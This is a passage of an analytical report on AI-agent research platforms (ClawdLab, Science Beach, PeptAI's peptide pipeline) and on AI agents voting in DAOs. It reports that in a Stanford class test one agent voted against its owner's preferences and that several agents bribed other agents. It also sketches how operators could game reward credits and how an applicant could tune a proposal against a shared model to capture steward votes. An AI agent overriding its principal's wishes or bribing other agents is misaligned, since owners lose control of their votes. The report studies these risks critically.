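Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only the development team's own agents had used the platform, that nobody had tried to deceive its checks, and that they had no data on how labs perform over time. They describe their argument as "architectural and economic rather than empirical". They also point out that they built the proposed solution to problems they had themselves diagnosed in Moltbook. All of them work for Bio.xyz or Molecule.

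### Three tiers of AI scientists

Weidener and colleagues place ClawdLab in the highest of three tiers, which they distinguish by how much of the work follows a plan fixed in advance.

| Tier | How it works | Examples | Main weakness, according to Weidener and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent does everything | The AI Scientist | Nobody independent challenges its reasoning |
| 2 | Several agents follow a set workflow | Google's AI Co-Scientist, BIOS | A critic can't halt the workflow |
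| 3 | Agents choose their own tasks within rules | ClawdLab | Errors and false agreement can spread without safeguards |

They argue that there is a limit to what the first two tiers can achieve. When every agent in a system runs on the same model, its internal debate is between copies of that model. Developers also have to rework the system to add a new model or tool, whereas the owner of a ClawdLab agent can replace its model without affecting the other agents.

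Systems in the lower tiers have much better results so far than ClawdLab, whose demonstration used protein records. A first-tier system from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks designed and tested more than 29,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and cut the cost of one protein by 40%. Google's AI Co-Scientist, in the second tier, proposed existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and laboratory experiments supported some of its suggestions.

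The main experimental evidence for the third tier comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared 180 arrangements of agents. Weidener and colleagues report that teams with predetermined coordination did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on tasks where each step depends on the last, and they blame rigid workflows. But losing to a single agent is an argument for the first tier, and it doesn't show that a freer team would have done better. In Kim and colleagues' study, agents without coordination also multiplied errors more than seventeenfold, while structured coordination limited much of this.

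ClawdLab's place in the third tier is also debatable. Weidener and colleagues stress that no central orchestrator directs the agents, but bio-xyz's table of roles lists orchestrating the lab as the PI's job. Agents pick their own tasks, but every result has to go through the PI before anyone can vote on it, and the PI decides what the lab investigates and when it has finished. This role is much like that of Google's supervisor agent, except that any participant might be able to supply the PI.

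### Since February 2026

The developers expected to add further defences before admitting outside agents, including filters against prompt injection and a monitor for agents that vote in clusters. ClawdLab's protocol explains how an agent can register and join a lab but doesn't mention either defence. bio-xyz's page shows no published releases of the software, and neither that page nor Bio Protocol's reports a trial with outside agents. In a later version of their paper, Weidener and colleagues added Beach.science, a looser public forum for agents.

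Others have taken up the idea of a shared space for AI scientists. On 16 March 2026, Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) announced a research exchange from Harvard where agents publish ideas, challenge each other's claims and use scientific tools. According to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*, the agents can run around the clock without human supervision. Fang and Gao, two of the researchers behind the exchange, still consider human scientists essential and are looking for ways to test the agents' hypotheses in real laboratories.

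The system in *pAI/MSc*, a paper from April, is deliberately less open-ended than ClawdLab. It produces research on the theory of machine learning and keeps people "on the loop". The paper still treats platforms like ClawdLab as useful experiments, because they show what breaks when developers relax the constraints on a workflow.

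## Science Beach and PeptAI: from agents' hypotheses to funded experiments

Science Beach (beach.science) is an open forum where AI agents and people post scientific hypotheses and criticise each other's. Molecule and Bio Protocol launched it in early 2026 as a less structured companion to ClawdLab. A ClawdLab agent has to join a lab and keep to its role, but on Science Beach any agent can respond to any post, and roles are only suggestions. In *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compare the site to informal encounters at conferences, where researchers from different groups discover that their work overlaps.

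The builders also want agents to pay for their own research, order laboratory experiments and earn money from useful results. PeptAI, which comes from the same companies and designs peptide drugs, is their most developed attempt to get an agent's idea into a laboratory.

### One agent's route to the laboratory

In March 2026, Molecule described the whole route in seven steps. A person first sets up an agent, usually on OpenClaw, and gives it a role, an objective and a funded wallet. The agent then installs a starter pack of skills, which includes instructions for using the site and a password for posting. One skill lets the agent query Aubrai for free, and another connects it to BIOS.

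The agent pays BIOS for each query through x402, a payment standard that lets a program attach a small sum to a web request. It posts the resulting hypothesis on the forum, where other agents and people can criticise it or develop it in another direction. The agent can also keep its work in a Molecule data room, which timestamps the idea and controls who can see it.

If a hypothesis looks promising, other agents are supposed to form a virtual lab around it, with the same five roles as in ClawdLab. The lab would order an experiment from a company that accepts requests from software. Contributors would then be paid in proportion to what each had added, though Molecule doesn't explain how anyone would measure that.

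| Step | State in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| A person sets up and funds the agent | Working |
| The agent pays BIOS for research | Working |
| The agent posts, and others criticise the post | Working |
| The agent records its idea as intellectual property | Tried: one agent had minted an IP-NFT and created a data room |
| Agents form a virtual lab | Tried with the builders' own agents |
| The lab commissions an experiment | Planned |
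| Contributors receive payment | Planned |

Some of the publicity went further. A post by avsa, an account on the social site Binance Square that reposts Bio Protocol's announcements, describes a virtual lab that ran for eight hours, commissioned experiments and paid its contributors with "zero committees, zero approval workflows". The post doesn't identify the lab, the experiments or any results. It appeared before a livestream on 18 March. At the livestream, the builders were still preparing to send off their first experiments, according to the transcript in AlphaGrowth's *Science Beach Virtual Lab Updates* (2026). BIO's event page, *Science Beach Livestream*, had advertised a live demonstration of designing and funding an experiment.

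### Two early runs

Weidener and colleagues describe two prototype runs on the forum. In one, an agent with molecular analysis skills proposed a hypothesis about how a protein binds a smaller molecule. It ran a preliminary computational analysis and posted both with little help.

The other agent, Kewai Three, needed more help. It had a template for analysing peptides (short chains of amino acids). It proposed a peptide to stop the protein MDM2 from disabling p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Its operator had to remind it to check intermediate results, tell it when to post and help it install software. Weidener and colleagues call this help mostly administrative, because the agent formed the hypothesis, chose the tools and assessed the limitations itself.

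That description understates the operator's role. At the livestream, a member of Molecule's team showed what appears to be the same run. He had asked the agent for a question that would lead to a testable peptide, prodded it several times, partly out of impatience, and then told it to post. In a human laboratory, the principal investigator usually decides what kind of question to pursue and when a result is ready to publish.

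Agents also have trouble staying on task without such prompts. Molecule's team was satisfied with the science when agents used their tools properly, but found that agents left running for long enough drifted off topic as their original instructions lost influence. Weidener and colleagues also report crashes that need a manual restart, so for now someone still has to check on the agents.

### From 52 agents to 746

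The forum grew quickly in its first weeks.

| Date | Agents | Hypotheses | Comments | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 52 | 924 | 2,206 | Not given | Weidener and colleagues |
| Early March | 42 | More than 1,100 | Not given | 47 | Product Hunt |
| 18 March | 608 | 2,300 | 11,000 | Almost 150 | AlphaGrowth |
| Shortly after 18 March | 746 | 3,280 | Not given | Not given | avsa |

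The builders gave the first three counts. The last count, also the latest known, comes only from the repost. The drop from 52 agents to 42 probably means someone reused an old figure or counted only active agents.

Between February and 18 March, the number of agents grew almost twelvefold, while the number of hypotheses grew only two and a half times. A competition with cash prizes ended on 13 March and probably attracted many newcomers who posted very little. Comments per hypothesis doubled from 2.4 to 4.8, which is encouraging if the comments contained real criticism.

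The number of independent participants is harder to work out. On 18 March there were about four agents for every registered person, far fewer than Moltbook's 88 per owner, but some owners may not have registered. An early user on Product Hunt suggested linking each agent to its owner's social media account to make it easier to tell who owned it.

### More ideas than anyone can test

A scientist who spent half an hour on each of the 3,280 hypotheses would need 41 full working weeks to read them all. Agents were adding at least 140 hypotheses a day, assuming the last two counts were no more than a week apart, so there would be thousands more by the time the scientist finished.

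Careful review would also be expensive. At VitaDAO's old rate of about $600 per reviewer, three reviewers would cost about $1,800 per hypothesis, or $5.9 million for the whole forum. A laboratory test is cheaper for some ideas. PeptAI's developers priced a first test of one peptide at $500 to $600, so it could make sense to test a peptide without expert review. But most ideas about ageing or disease need tests in animals or patients, and somebody has to choose among those ideas before spending the money.

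The essay *Evaluating LLM hypothesis generation in biology is hard* explains why reading hypotheses isn't enough to choose among them. A hypothesis is valuable if it leads to informative experiments. A surprising result may mean that either the hypothesis or the experiment was wrong, and finding out which often takes further experiments.

The forum may also hold far fewer distinct ideas than its count suggests. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) gave several systems that write research proposals the same call for papers on AI in science. Six produced versions of one idea, an AI scientist that tries to disprove its own hypotheses. A system that chose medical imaging instead got low marks for method and insight. Agents on Science Beach have different owners and objectives, which should make their ideas more varied, but many get their science from the same two sources, Aubrai and BIOS.

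*Links on agent swarms and autonomous/agent-mediated science*, one reader's compilation, reports that the forum's signal-to-noise ratio "isn't the highest" but that some agents were "genuinely better than others". If so, a good ranking system would be very useful.

### Paying agents in computing credits

The planned ranking system would score each contribution for rigour, novelty and usefulness to other agents. A diagram of the system also lists reproducibility as a criterion. Higher scores would earn more inference credits, which pay for running a language model. There would be no minimum score, because Weidener and colleagues think that even an unfinished idea can prompt good work by someone else. An agent that earned more credits than it used could keep running indefinitely.

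Each measure has a weakness:

- Rigour: the plan doesn't specify who or what would judge it.
- Novelty: the comparison is with other work on the forum, so an idea that scientists published twenty years ago could count as new.
- Usefulness: the measure is how much other agents engage with a post and cite it. This brings back the popularity contest that the builders wanted to avoid after Moltbook.

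By March the builders had in mind a better version that would reward agents for working on other agents' ideas. According to avsa, an agent would earn points for checking whether an idea was new, adding a computed result or finding a flaw in the method. Agents that only posted their own ideas would not advance. This would direct effort to testing and developing existing ideas, work that gets too little attention now.

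An operator could still cheat. Suppose the forum paid 50 cents in credits for a novelty check, and an honest check took one short BIOS run at 20 cents. An operator with ten agents could have each agent post one idea and check the other nine ideas. The 90 checks would cost $18 and earn $45, a profit of $27. With twenty agents there would be 380 checks and a profit of $114, so doubling the number of agents would more than quadruple the profit. The operator could spend the credits on another round. A less scrupulous operator would skip BIOS and have a cheap model write something that looked like a novelty check.

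Lowering the payment wouldn't solve this, because honest reviewers would start losing money before the cheats did. Refusing to pay for reviews between agents with the same owner would be a better defence, but the forum would need to know who owned each agent. It could also have scientists audit a random sample of reviews and take back the credits for bad ones. Paying in credits helps a little, since credits are less tempting to steal than cash if they buy only computing time.

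Accounts conflict on how much of this exists. The Product Hunt launch post described hypotheses as already passing through quality gates. When Weidener and colleagues wrote in February, they had not deployed the reward system and had no data from the gates. At the livestream on 18 March, scoring was still part of the "next phase".

Molecule plans to use the score only to shortlist the hypotheses with the most "traction and scientific credibility". Then "we post a bounty against one" for a laboratory scientist to claim. "We" appears to mean the company, in which case people at Molecule would choose which experiment to fund from a shortlist that agents had helped to make.

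### The $2,500 competition

The closest thing to a ranking experiment was a one-week competition that ended on 13 March, with $2,500 in prizes. One track rewarded the best hypothesis written by an AI, judged on novelty, testability and use of real literature. The other rewarded operators who shared their agent's full configuration and whose agent ran all week without drifting, crashing or overspending. Molecule didn't name the judges in its announcement.

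An agent called Professor Psyduck won the hypothesis track. Its owner, a member of the public, had installed the site's skills and asked it for an idea. Product Hunt had advertised "real funding" for the best hypothesis, but at the time of the livestream there was no experiment yet. The next step was a manual check by a scientist at Molecule, who found the result interesting.

The hypothesis the researcher picked out came from an agent that had consistently reviewed others' work, not from the agent with the most posts. avsa calls this an encouraging early data point for the new scoring system. But it is only one case, and the researcher may have known which agents were active reviewers. A proper test would take little work. Scientists could rate a random sample of a hundred hypotheses without seeing the scores, and the builders could check whether the scores predicted the ratings.

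### PeptAI's nine gates

PeptAI deals with a narrower version of the selection problem. According to BIO's launch page for the project, *Introducing PeptAI*, each agent works around the clock on a single receptor, a protein through which a cell responds to a particular signal. The agent designs peptides that might activate the receptor and screens them through nine gates.

*Nine-Gate Discipline for Computational Drug Discovery*, a set of notes on STRC Wiki by an outsider working on an inherited form of deafness, lists what the gates check. Before the first gate, a calibration step sets the pass marks using molecules already known to bind or not to bind.

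| Gates | What they check |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The peptide's predicted shape, how it sits in the receptor, and whether it touches the same points as known activators |
| 4–5 | How tightly it should bind, and whether it stays stable in a simulation |
| 6–8 | Whether enzymes will cut it up, whether it will dissolve or clump, and whether it may be toxic or hit the wrong target |
| 9 | Whether it works in a laboratory |

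Molecule's team set the gates in this process by hand and keeps revising them as new tools appear, one of its scientists explained at the livestream. The agent decides whether a peptide passes and starts the next step without a person interpreting the result, according to STRC Wiki's *Bankless / PeptAI* (2026). A computed score can't override the laboratory gate. The agents publish every decision, including failures, which makes it harder to hide bad results.

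The gates' usefulness depends on how accurate the predictions behind them are. The same scientist said on the livestream that when researchers compared the best computational tools with laboratory results, most predictions were close to random. He expected to need three to five rounds of laboratory tests to optimise a peptide. If the predictions are that weak, a peptide that has passed eight computed gates may be hardly more likely to work than one that failed some of them.

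PeptAI's developers have also proposed ranking candidates by a single score, which Molecule gives as 0.5 × binding + 0.3 × drug-likeness + 0.2 × ease of synthesis. Suppose one peptide scores 0.9 for binding, 0.3 for drug-likeness and 0.9 for synthesis, and another scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The totals are 0.72 and 0.70, so the first ranks higher even though its low drug-likeness would make it a poor drug. A gate requiring a drug-likeness score above 0.3 would have rejected it. The formula also gives half the weight to binding, which the tools predict poorly.

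### OX2R-004: who chose what

In April 2026, Bio Protocol's chief executive announced that PeptAI had designed a new drug candidate for ADHD in about 24 hours. The BIO token rose 105% on the news, according to Delphi Digital's *AI Drug Discovery*.

The candidate, OX2R-004, is a chain of 18 amino acids meant to activate orexin receptor 2. Orexin is a brain signal that helps keep people awake. According to Molecule's project page, children with ADHD who have never taken medication have lower orexin levels, so activating the receptor might help them. At least three other drugs that activate the receptor are in clinical development, all of them small molecules for narcolepsy. Nobody has shown that this approach works for ADHD.

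| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The disease and the receptor | Unclear |
| The gates | Molecule's team |
| The sequence of amino acids | The agent |
| Pass or fail at each computed gate | The agent |
| Whether to go on despite warnings | Unclear |
| Whether to order a laboratory test | Unclear |

The choice of disease matters most because the promise of this kind of research is that neglected patients will finally get attention. *How AI Rewires DeSci* (Christopher, 2026) credits PeptAI with choosing a problem that no well-funded institution had taken on. But people may have chosen the single receptor that the agent worked on for OX2R-004. In the team's trial run in March, people chose the hormone GLP-1, a backbone from the drug semaglutide and three design briefs, including one to "go crazy". BIO promises that holders of the PEPTAI token will have a say in future targets.

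It is also unclear who approved OX2R-004. According to STRC Wiki, only peptides that clear all eight computed gates are recommended for synthesis. The pipeline raised a warning about OX2R-004 at gate 6, because enzymes would probably break it down quickly. It raised another about selectivity, because the part the peptide would bind is 90–100% the same in orexin receptors 1 and 2. BIO's launch page nonetheless describes the lead candidate as ready for the laboratory. The agent may treat such warnings as conditional passes, which the team's March trial allowed, or a person may have decided to go ahead.

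Someone responded to the gate 6 warning with a modified version, OX2R-004-S1, which has two amino acids in mirror-image form to make it harder for enzymes to cut. Molecule reports that the predicted half-life in blood rose from 15 to 55 minutes and the number of predicted cutting sites fell from 34 to 28. A chain of 18 amino acids has only 17 links, so the count must include some links more than once, probably because several enzymes can cut them. Molecule doesn't state whether the agent or a person designed the change.

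The project page lists PeptAI as "Research Lead". Molecule's page for the PeptAI project as a whole lists four owners and shows the agent as a contributor, so the title doesn't mean the agent is in charge.

### Who pays for the laboratory

According to BIO's launch page, agents pay for their own synthesis at Adaptyv Bio, an automated laboratory, through x402. This is at least technically plausible, because the laboratory accepts orders from people and agents through its software interface. In March, however, a person was still checking by hand whether each peptide could be made.

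The money comes from people, even if an agent sends the payment. BIO planned to raise $50,000 through the PEPTAI token and release $25,000 of it first, with the rest depending on scientific milestones. At the April prices, $25,000 would buy about 40 first tests, or 16 full validations at up to $1,500 each. The launch page doesn't mention a spending limit for the agents or a person who approves their orders. According to DEX Screener's *Peptai*, by June the token was trading at a valuation of about $1 million, the same as BIO's planned starting valuation.

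Probably no one had paid for a test of OX2R-004 when the news broke. Delphi Digital writes that the laboratory work "cost a few thousand dollars", as if it had already been done. Christopher reports only that PeptAI had priced the work, and Molecule's later pages support Christopher's account.

Small tests make it easier to stop a failing project. The team argued at the livestream that a startup has to raise a large sum and then keep going, whereas a project that raises money for one small experiment can stop if the experiment fails. But a token that doubles in price before any laboratory test gives its holders a reason to prefer announcements to experiments.

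### What has been measured

In October 2026, Molecule's page for OX2R-004-S1 still described all the evidence as "purely computational". Neither version of the peptide has a public laboratory result, so it isn't known whether OX2R-004 binds its receptor.

In June, PeptAI (2026) announced in *PeptAI Update* a laboratory result for a different receptor, VEGFR2. It had validated an assay, or test procedure, using molecules known to bind, engineered variants and a scrambled sequence that should not bind. This is a sensible first step, because the test is useless unless it can tell a real binder from a scrambled one. But this work checked only the test, not the agent's designs, and it is unclear who approved or paid for it. Molecule's page for the whole project still listed "zero proprietary experimental data" in late November, which seems to leave out this result.

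Other AI systems have got further. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* reports that tests on cells have supported Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs and an eye disease candidate from a system called Robin. Adaptyv Bio's *Navigating the multi-property maze for therapeutic peptide design* gives a rough idea of the odds for peptides. Adaptyv tested 24 peptides from an AI model at the University of Pennsylvania, and six bound their target.

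If PeptAI's designs did equally well, each would have a one in four chance of binding. Testing ten would give a 94% chance of at least one success, for $5,000 to $6,000 at the April price. The 94% figure assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently, and the orexin receptor may be a harder target. Still, testing ten reasonable designs looks like a better use of money than trying to pick the best one on a computer.

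The tests planned for OX2R-004-S1 are well chosen. Adaptyv would compare it with the original peptide and with natural orexin-B, and check whether it also binds receptor 1. Ginkgo Bioworks would test whether the best binders activate the target receptor, since a molecule can bind a receptor without activating it. Another test would measure how long the peptide survives in blood plasma.

Good results would show that the peptide works on the receptor in a dish, but not that it can reach the brain, which peptides rarely do from the bloodstream. The project proposes a nasal spray with tiny particles to carry the peptide, but that is also untested. Christopher estimates that the next stage, safety testing before human trials, would cost $500,000 to $2 million, 10 to 40 times what PeptAI set out to raise.

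## AI agents as voters in DAOs

In research DAOs, agents already propose experiments and advise on funding, but people still cast the votes that commit the money. Letting an agent vote is a larger step than letting it advise, because members can't ignore a poor vote the way they can ignore a poor literature summary. The vote counts even if nobody reads the reasons behind it.

The main argument for AI voters is that few DAO members vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found average participation of 6.3% in DAOs, with the top tenth of voters controlling 76.2% of the voting power. At VitaDAO, thirteen voters were enough to approve the Guardians. An agent could vote on every proposal with little effort from the member it represents, but that helps only if it votes well.

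### An agent and 3,383 old votes

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 3,383 proposals that eight DAOs had already voted on and compared its choices with the results. The eight are mostly financial services, such as Aave for lending and Uniswap for exchanging tokens, and none is a research DAO. Many of their proposals concern loan limits or which tokens to accept as collateral.

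The agent starts from a proposal's page on Snapshot, a website where DAOs vote. Four tools then collect evidence:

- the proposal's text and options, the votes cast, and similar past proposals
- the forum discussion, with a score for how far the comments support the proposal
- the course of the voting, including which option led and whether a late surge changed the result
- the price of the DAO's token and the money deposited in its services, from three days before a vote to three days after

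GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reads this material, picks one option and writes a justification. Its instructions are to maximise the organisation's long-term growth, to treat the running tally as only one piece of evidence, and to learn from past proposals that preceded a fall in price.

Capponi and colleagues measured agreement in three ways. The simplest is how often the agent's choice won. The token-weighted measure is the share of voting power cast for the agent's choice, and the headcount measure is the share of voters who made that choice. If one holder with 900 tokens votes yes and two holders with 50 each vote no, an agent that votes yes matches the result, 90% of the voting power and a third of the voters.

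The agent picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had taken part in at least five votes. Its agreement averaged 91% on both of the other measures. Capponi and colleagues conclude that an agent could stand in for an average voter, though they call the work preliminary.

The agent's real lead over people is probably much smaller than 16 points. The human figures in the paper's breakdown by proposal type average about 88% when weighted by the number of proposals. A third comparison gives the agent 91.2% and human voters 90.8%, but the paper elsewhere reports the same two figures as the agent's own token-weighted and headcount scores, so this comparison may be between the agent and itself.

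### Most of the votes were easy

The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, and votes this one-sided are easy to predict. In a DAO that approves 95% of proposals, a program that always voted yes would match the result 95% of the time. Capponi and colleagues don't report how such a program would have scored.

The agent did best where the answer was most predictable. It matched 99.1% of results on two-option proposals that called for a change. On two-option proposals that didn't, it matched 63.7%, compared with 61.2% for human voters. On proposals with more options and no call for change, it did worse than human voters, matching 35.7% of results compared with their 42.1%.

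Capponi and colleagues also analysed 156 contested votes, in which the winner had at most 60% of the voting power. The agent picked the winner in 54.2% of them, and in 58.1% of those with two options, which is not much better than a coin toss. Capponi and colleagues argue that the agent still has an advantage over people in these votes, but they give no human figure for comparison. The agent agreed with 66.8% of voters but only 45.3% of the voting power, so it tended to side with the many small holders against the few large ones.

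The agent initially had access to the running tally. When Capponi and colleagues gave it only the information available before voting began, it still picked the winning option 91.7% of the time and changed its choice on just 134 proposals. The model's training data may, however, have included the results of older votes.

### Agreement and good judgement

Agreement with past votes is the wrong measure of an agent's judgement because it assumes the voters were right. When voters approved a bad proposal, the agent got a point for approving it too and would have lost that point by rejecting it. An agent with better judgement than the voters could therefore score lower than one that copied them.

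Capponi and colleagues tried to get around this by checking how the market reacted. On two-option proposals that called for a change, the token's price rose after 45.9% of the decisions the agent supported and 45.7% of those the DAO made. We can learn very little from this comparison because the agent and the DAO nearly always made the same decision. Where they disagreed, we can't observe how the price would have moved if the DAO had followed the agent.

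Some of the study applies to scientific proposals. A research DAO could use an agent that reads every proposal, summarises the discussion and gives reasons for its choice. A careful agent might have pointed out that VitaDAO's members were voting on a $500,000 loan with no stated interest rate or repayment date.

The 92.5% figure doesn't apply to research funding votes. About 14% of the proposals in the study asked for funding, but for purposes such as deploying technology or creating management roles rather than research. Forum sentiment and past votes are weak evidence of whether an experiment has a suitable control group, and a token's price three days after a vote doesn't indicate the results of a mouse study due in 2028. Several of VitaDAO's research votes had no opposition, so a program that always voted yes would match those outcomes without evaluating the science.

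In a better test, testers would ask the agent for predictions they can check later, such as the chance that a project will reach a named milestone by a certain date. The agent would make these predictions before voting opened, on proposals written after the model's training data ended. Testers could then compare its record with those of the DAO's expert reviewers and of a program that always predicts success.

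A DAO would learn the outcomes only of projects it had funded. To find out whether the agent or the voters had been wrong to reject a proposal, it could fund a few of the proposals on which they disagreed, chosen by lottery. The results would take years, so it would make sense to start by testing whether the agent catches planted errors. For example, a toxicologist could put an unsafe dose into each of ten old proposals and see within an afternoon how many the agent caught.

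### One agent voting for many people

Some DAOs have let agents vote without waiting for such tests. Cybergov votes automatically on spending proposals at Polkadot, a blockchain with a shared treasury. The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, delegated voting power to Cybergov. Three language models assess each proposal separately, and the system combines their answers into one vote.

A single developer built Cybergov to run without human help, from fetching a proposal to posting its vote and reasons. It publishes its models' inputs and outputs and records a hash of them on the blockchain, so outsiders can check for tampering. Anyone who objects to a vote can publicly ask for a new one. In one published vote, a model called Caspar abstained because the proposal was only a correction notice that asked for no money.

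Cybergov also abstains when a proposal relies heavily on outside links, because the linked pages might change after the vote. This precaution is reasonable, but scientific proposals usually rely on linked papers and data, so the same rule could make an agent abstain on many of a research DAO's proposals. The developer also acknowledges that this version judges whether a proposal looks good, not whether the team is likely to deliver.

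Other systems offer AI delegates to ordinary members. DeGov has one agent per DAO, which votes on behalf of everyone who delegates to it. According to its documentation, members no longer need to monitor proposals. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes several agents with declared biases, including one that favours public goods, so members can pick the agent whose bias they share.

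In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider suggests a different kind of shared agent, a bot that would run an online community's affairs according to a constitution the community writes in plain language. The constitution could still require votes or let a supermajority overrule the bot. Schneider came to the idea reluctantly, having doubted that AI models could be neutral enough to help govern anything.

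### One agent for each member

In February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed giving every DAO member a separate AI agent, called a steward. According to *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026), each steward would learn from its owner's past messages and stated values and vote as the owner would. Unlike a single delegate, who casts everyone's votes the same way, stewards could vote against each other because their owners want different things.

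Buterin's case starts from a shortage of attention, because DAOs face thousands of decisions in many fields and most people lack the time or skill to be expert in even one. He had made a related point in January, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), saying that people who have to make decisions every week take part eagerly for the first month and then lose interest.

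The usual remedy for low participation is to delegate votes to someone more active, but this concentrates power in a few people. Members who delegate also have no further influence over individual decisions, which Buterin finds disempowering, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. An AI steward would handle routine votes and refer important ones to its owner. Blockonomi's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines How AI Could Strengthen Decentralized Governance* adds that when a steward was unsure how its owner would vote, it would give them the relevant background and ask.

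Under the plan, a zero-knowledge proof would let members show that they were entitled to vote without revealing their wallet or their choice. This would make bribery harder, because a briber couldn't check whether the voter had voted as agreed. It would also stop small holders from copying how large holders vote.

Stewards could also examine confidential material inside sealed hardware, or through multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without any of them seeing all the data. Either method would reveal only the steward's judgement. This could be valuable to a research DAO, whose members can't assess an unpatented compound without details that the inventors need to keep secret.

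Buterin would use prediction markets to handle the large number of proposals that AI makes possible. Agents would bet on whether a proposal was likely to pass, and good bets would earn money. This is a weakness for science because it rewards agents for predicting how voters will vote. If most votes came from stewards built on one model, the easiest way to win would be to run that model on the proposal. The *BIO.ai Roadmap* suggests betting on whether a hypothesis succeeds, which would take longer to pay out but would reward people for being right about the science.

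### Can an agent vote as its owner would?

A class at Stanford tried something close to Buterin's idea. According to Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, about thirty students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later be used in a test. About a week later, each student trained an agent by talking to it about their views. The agents then voted on the same ten proposals.

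On average, the agents matched their owners 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two agents matched on all ten. One of their owners, a student, had told her agent to ask the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other, also a student, had told his to argue with him.

The class then put the agents in a mock legislature, where they could trade tokens for votes and their owners could not intervene. One agent voted against all its owner's preferences and gave no clear reason. Many others bribed agents that were already voting the way they wanted.

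These were small models with one session of training, and a steward that learned from years of messages might do far better. The test is a good way to evaluate stewards, and better than comparing them with election results, because it records what each owner wanted before the agent votes. A research DAO could repeat it with twenty members and its last ten proposals.

A harder problem was that the students often didn't know what they thought. This would be common in a research DAO. Most token holders have no opinion on whether twelve mice per group are enough, so a steward has no preference to follow and has to rely on the model's judgement. Stewards with very different owners could therefore vote the same way on technical questions.

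### Giving the vote back to people

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with Buterin about the problem but objects to his solution. It proposes instead that people vote directly and in secret, that nobody see a running tally, and that AI agents be allowed to read information but never to vote. The objection is serious because a person who never votes may stop following the issues and become unable to correct the agent. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) gives the same warning about company shareholders and calls for strong oversight of their agents' actions.

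BeTrueCore's own design is less persuasive. It has not been built, and it would require each participant to make seven decisions a day, taking up to two hours. The forum post received no replies, but Buterin's point that people lose interest after a month is a good objection to the design. Secret human voting solves the problem of pressure from large holders but does not reduce the time that voting takes.

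Using agents may not save as much time as Buterin hopes. Schneider cites research by the Metagov project suggesting that AI mostly moves people's effort from governing to managing the bots. A steward's owner would have to train it, check its votes and notice when it went wrong.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies one compromise between the two positions, in which agents deliberate on behalf of people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* explains that each agent learns a person's views, joins a discussion with the other agents, and then returns to the person for revision. This keeps people involved and exposes them to other arguments, but they still have to find time for the revision.

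A DAO could also pay a few people to study proposals carefully. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models delegates who are paid to vote but must spend effort to become informed. It shows that a fixed budget limits how accurate a large committee can be. Paying delegates only when they are on the winning side, and that side is large enough, can produce more effort and better decisions, but it may also lead them to vote against their own judgement. A research DAO with little money would probably do better to pay three good reviewers than thirty casual ones.

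### Sixty agents with the same mistake

The hearing-loss DAO from the start of this report can show what happens when stewards share an error. It has 100 members with one token each, who are considering a $75,000 proposal to test a drug at a dose that would damage the kidneys. Fifteen members vote. Ten have noticed the problem and vote against, five vote in favour, and the DAO rejects the proposal.

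Now sixty of the other members get stewards, all built on one model. The model misreads the units in the toxicity table and concludes that the dose is safe. The owners disagree about many things, but all would support a safe and promising drug, so all sixty stewards vote in favour. Turnout rises from 15% to 75%, and the proposal passes by 65 votes to 10. Just 33 stewards making this error would have been enough, because even if the other 27 voted against, the proposal would pass by 38 to 37.

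This was a single unlucky vote. The table shows what happens on average if each person is right 60% of the time and people make their mistakes independently.

| Who votes | Turnout | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people | 15% | 79% |
| 15 people and 60 agents, each agent right 70% of the time, with independent errors | 75% | More than 99.9% |
| 15 people and 60 agents, each agent right 70% of the time, all making the same errors | 75% | 70% |

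In the last row, the DAO decides worse than it did with fifteen voters, even though each agent is a better judge than each person. The agents' sixty identical votes always outnumber the fifteen human votes, so one model in effect makes the DAO's decisions. Higher turnout therefore makes the result worse whenever the model is right less often than the human majority, which was right 79% of the time here. If each person were right 70% of the time, the human majority would be right 95% of the time, and the model would have to be right more often than that to improve the result.

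The agents compare better with human voters when a few people dominate the human vote. If one of the fifteen held most of the tokens cast, the DAO would be right only as often as that person, which is 60% of the time. Sixty stewards with enough tokens to outvote that holder would improve the result even if they all made the same mistakes.

Real stewards would fall somewhere between the last two rows. They would differ most on questions of value, such as whether to fund work on children's or old people's hearing, because they would follow their owners' preferences. They would differ least on questions of fact, such as whether a dose is safe, and scientific funding depends heavily on such questions.

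Shared errors also make the vote easier to manipulate. An applicant who knew which model the stewards used could test drafts of a proposal on it until one passed, and so win sixty votes at once. The company behind the model could also shift those votes unintentionally by changing it. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* notes that AI models run in the cloud and can change from one day to the next.

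Buterin's main safeguard is for a steward to consult its owner when it is unsure how the owner would vote. This wouldn't catch the misread units, because the stewards would be quite sure that their owners wanted a safe drug. Sending every large grant to the owners would work better, provided they read the toxicity table themselves rather than the steward's summary.

Using several models also helps, as long as they make different mistakes. Cybergov's developer chose three models partly for this reason.

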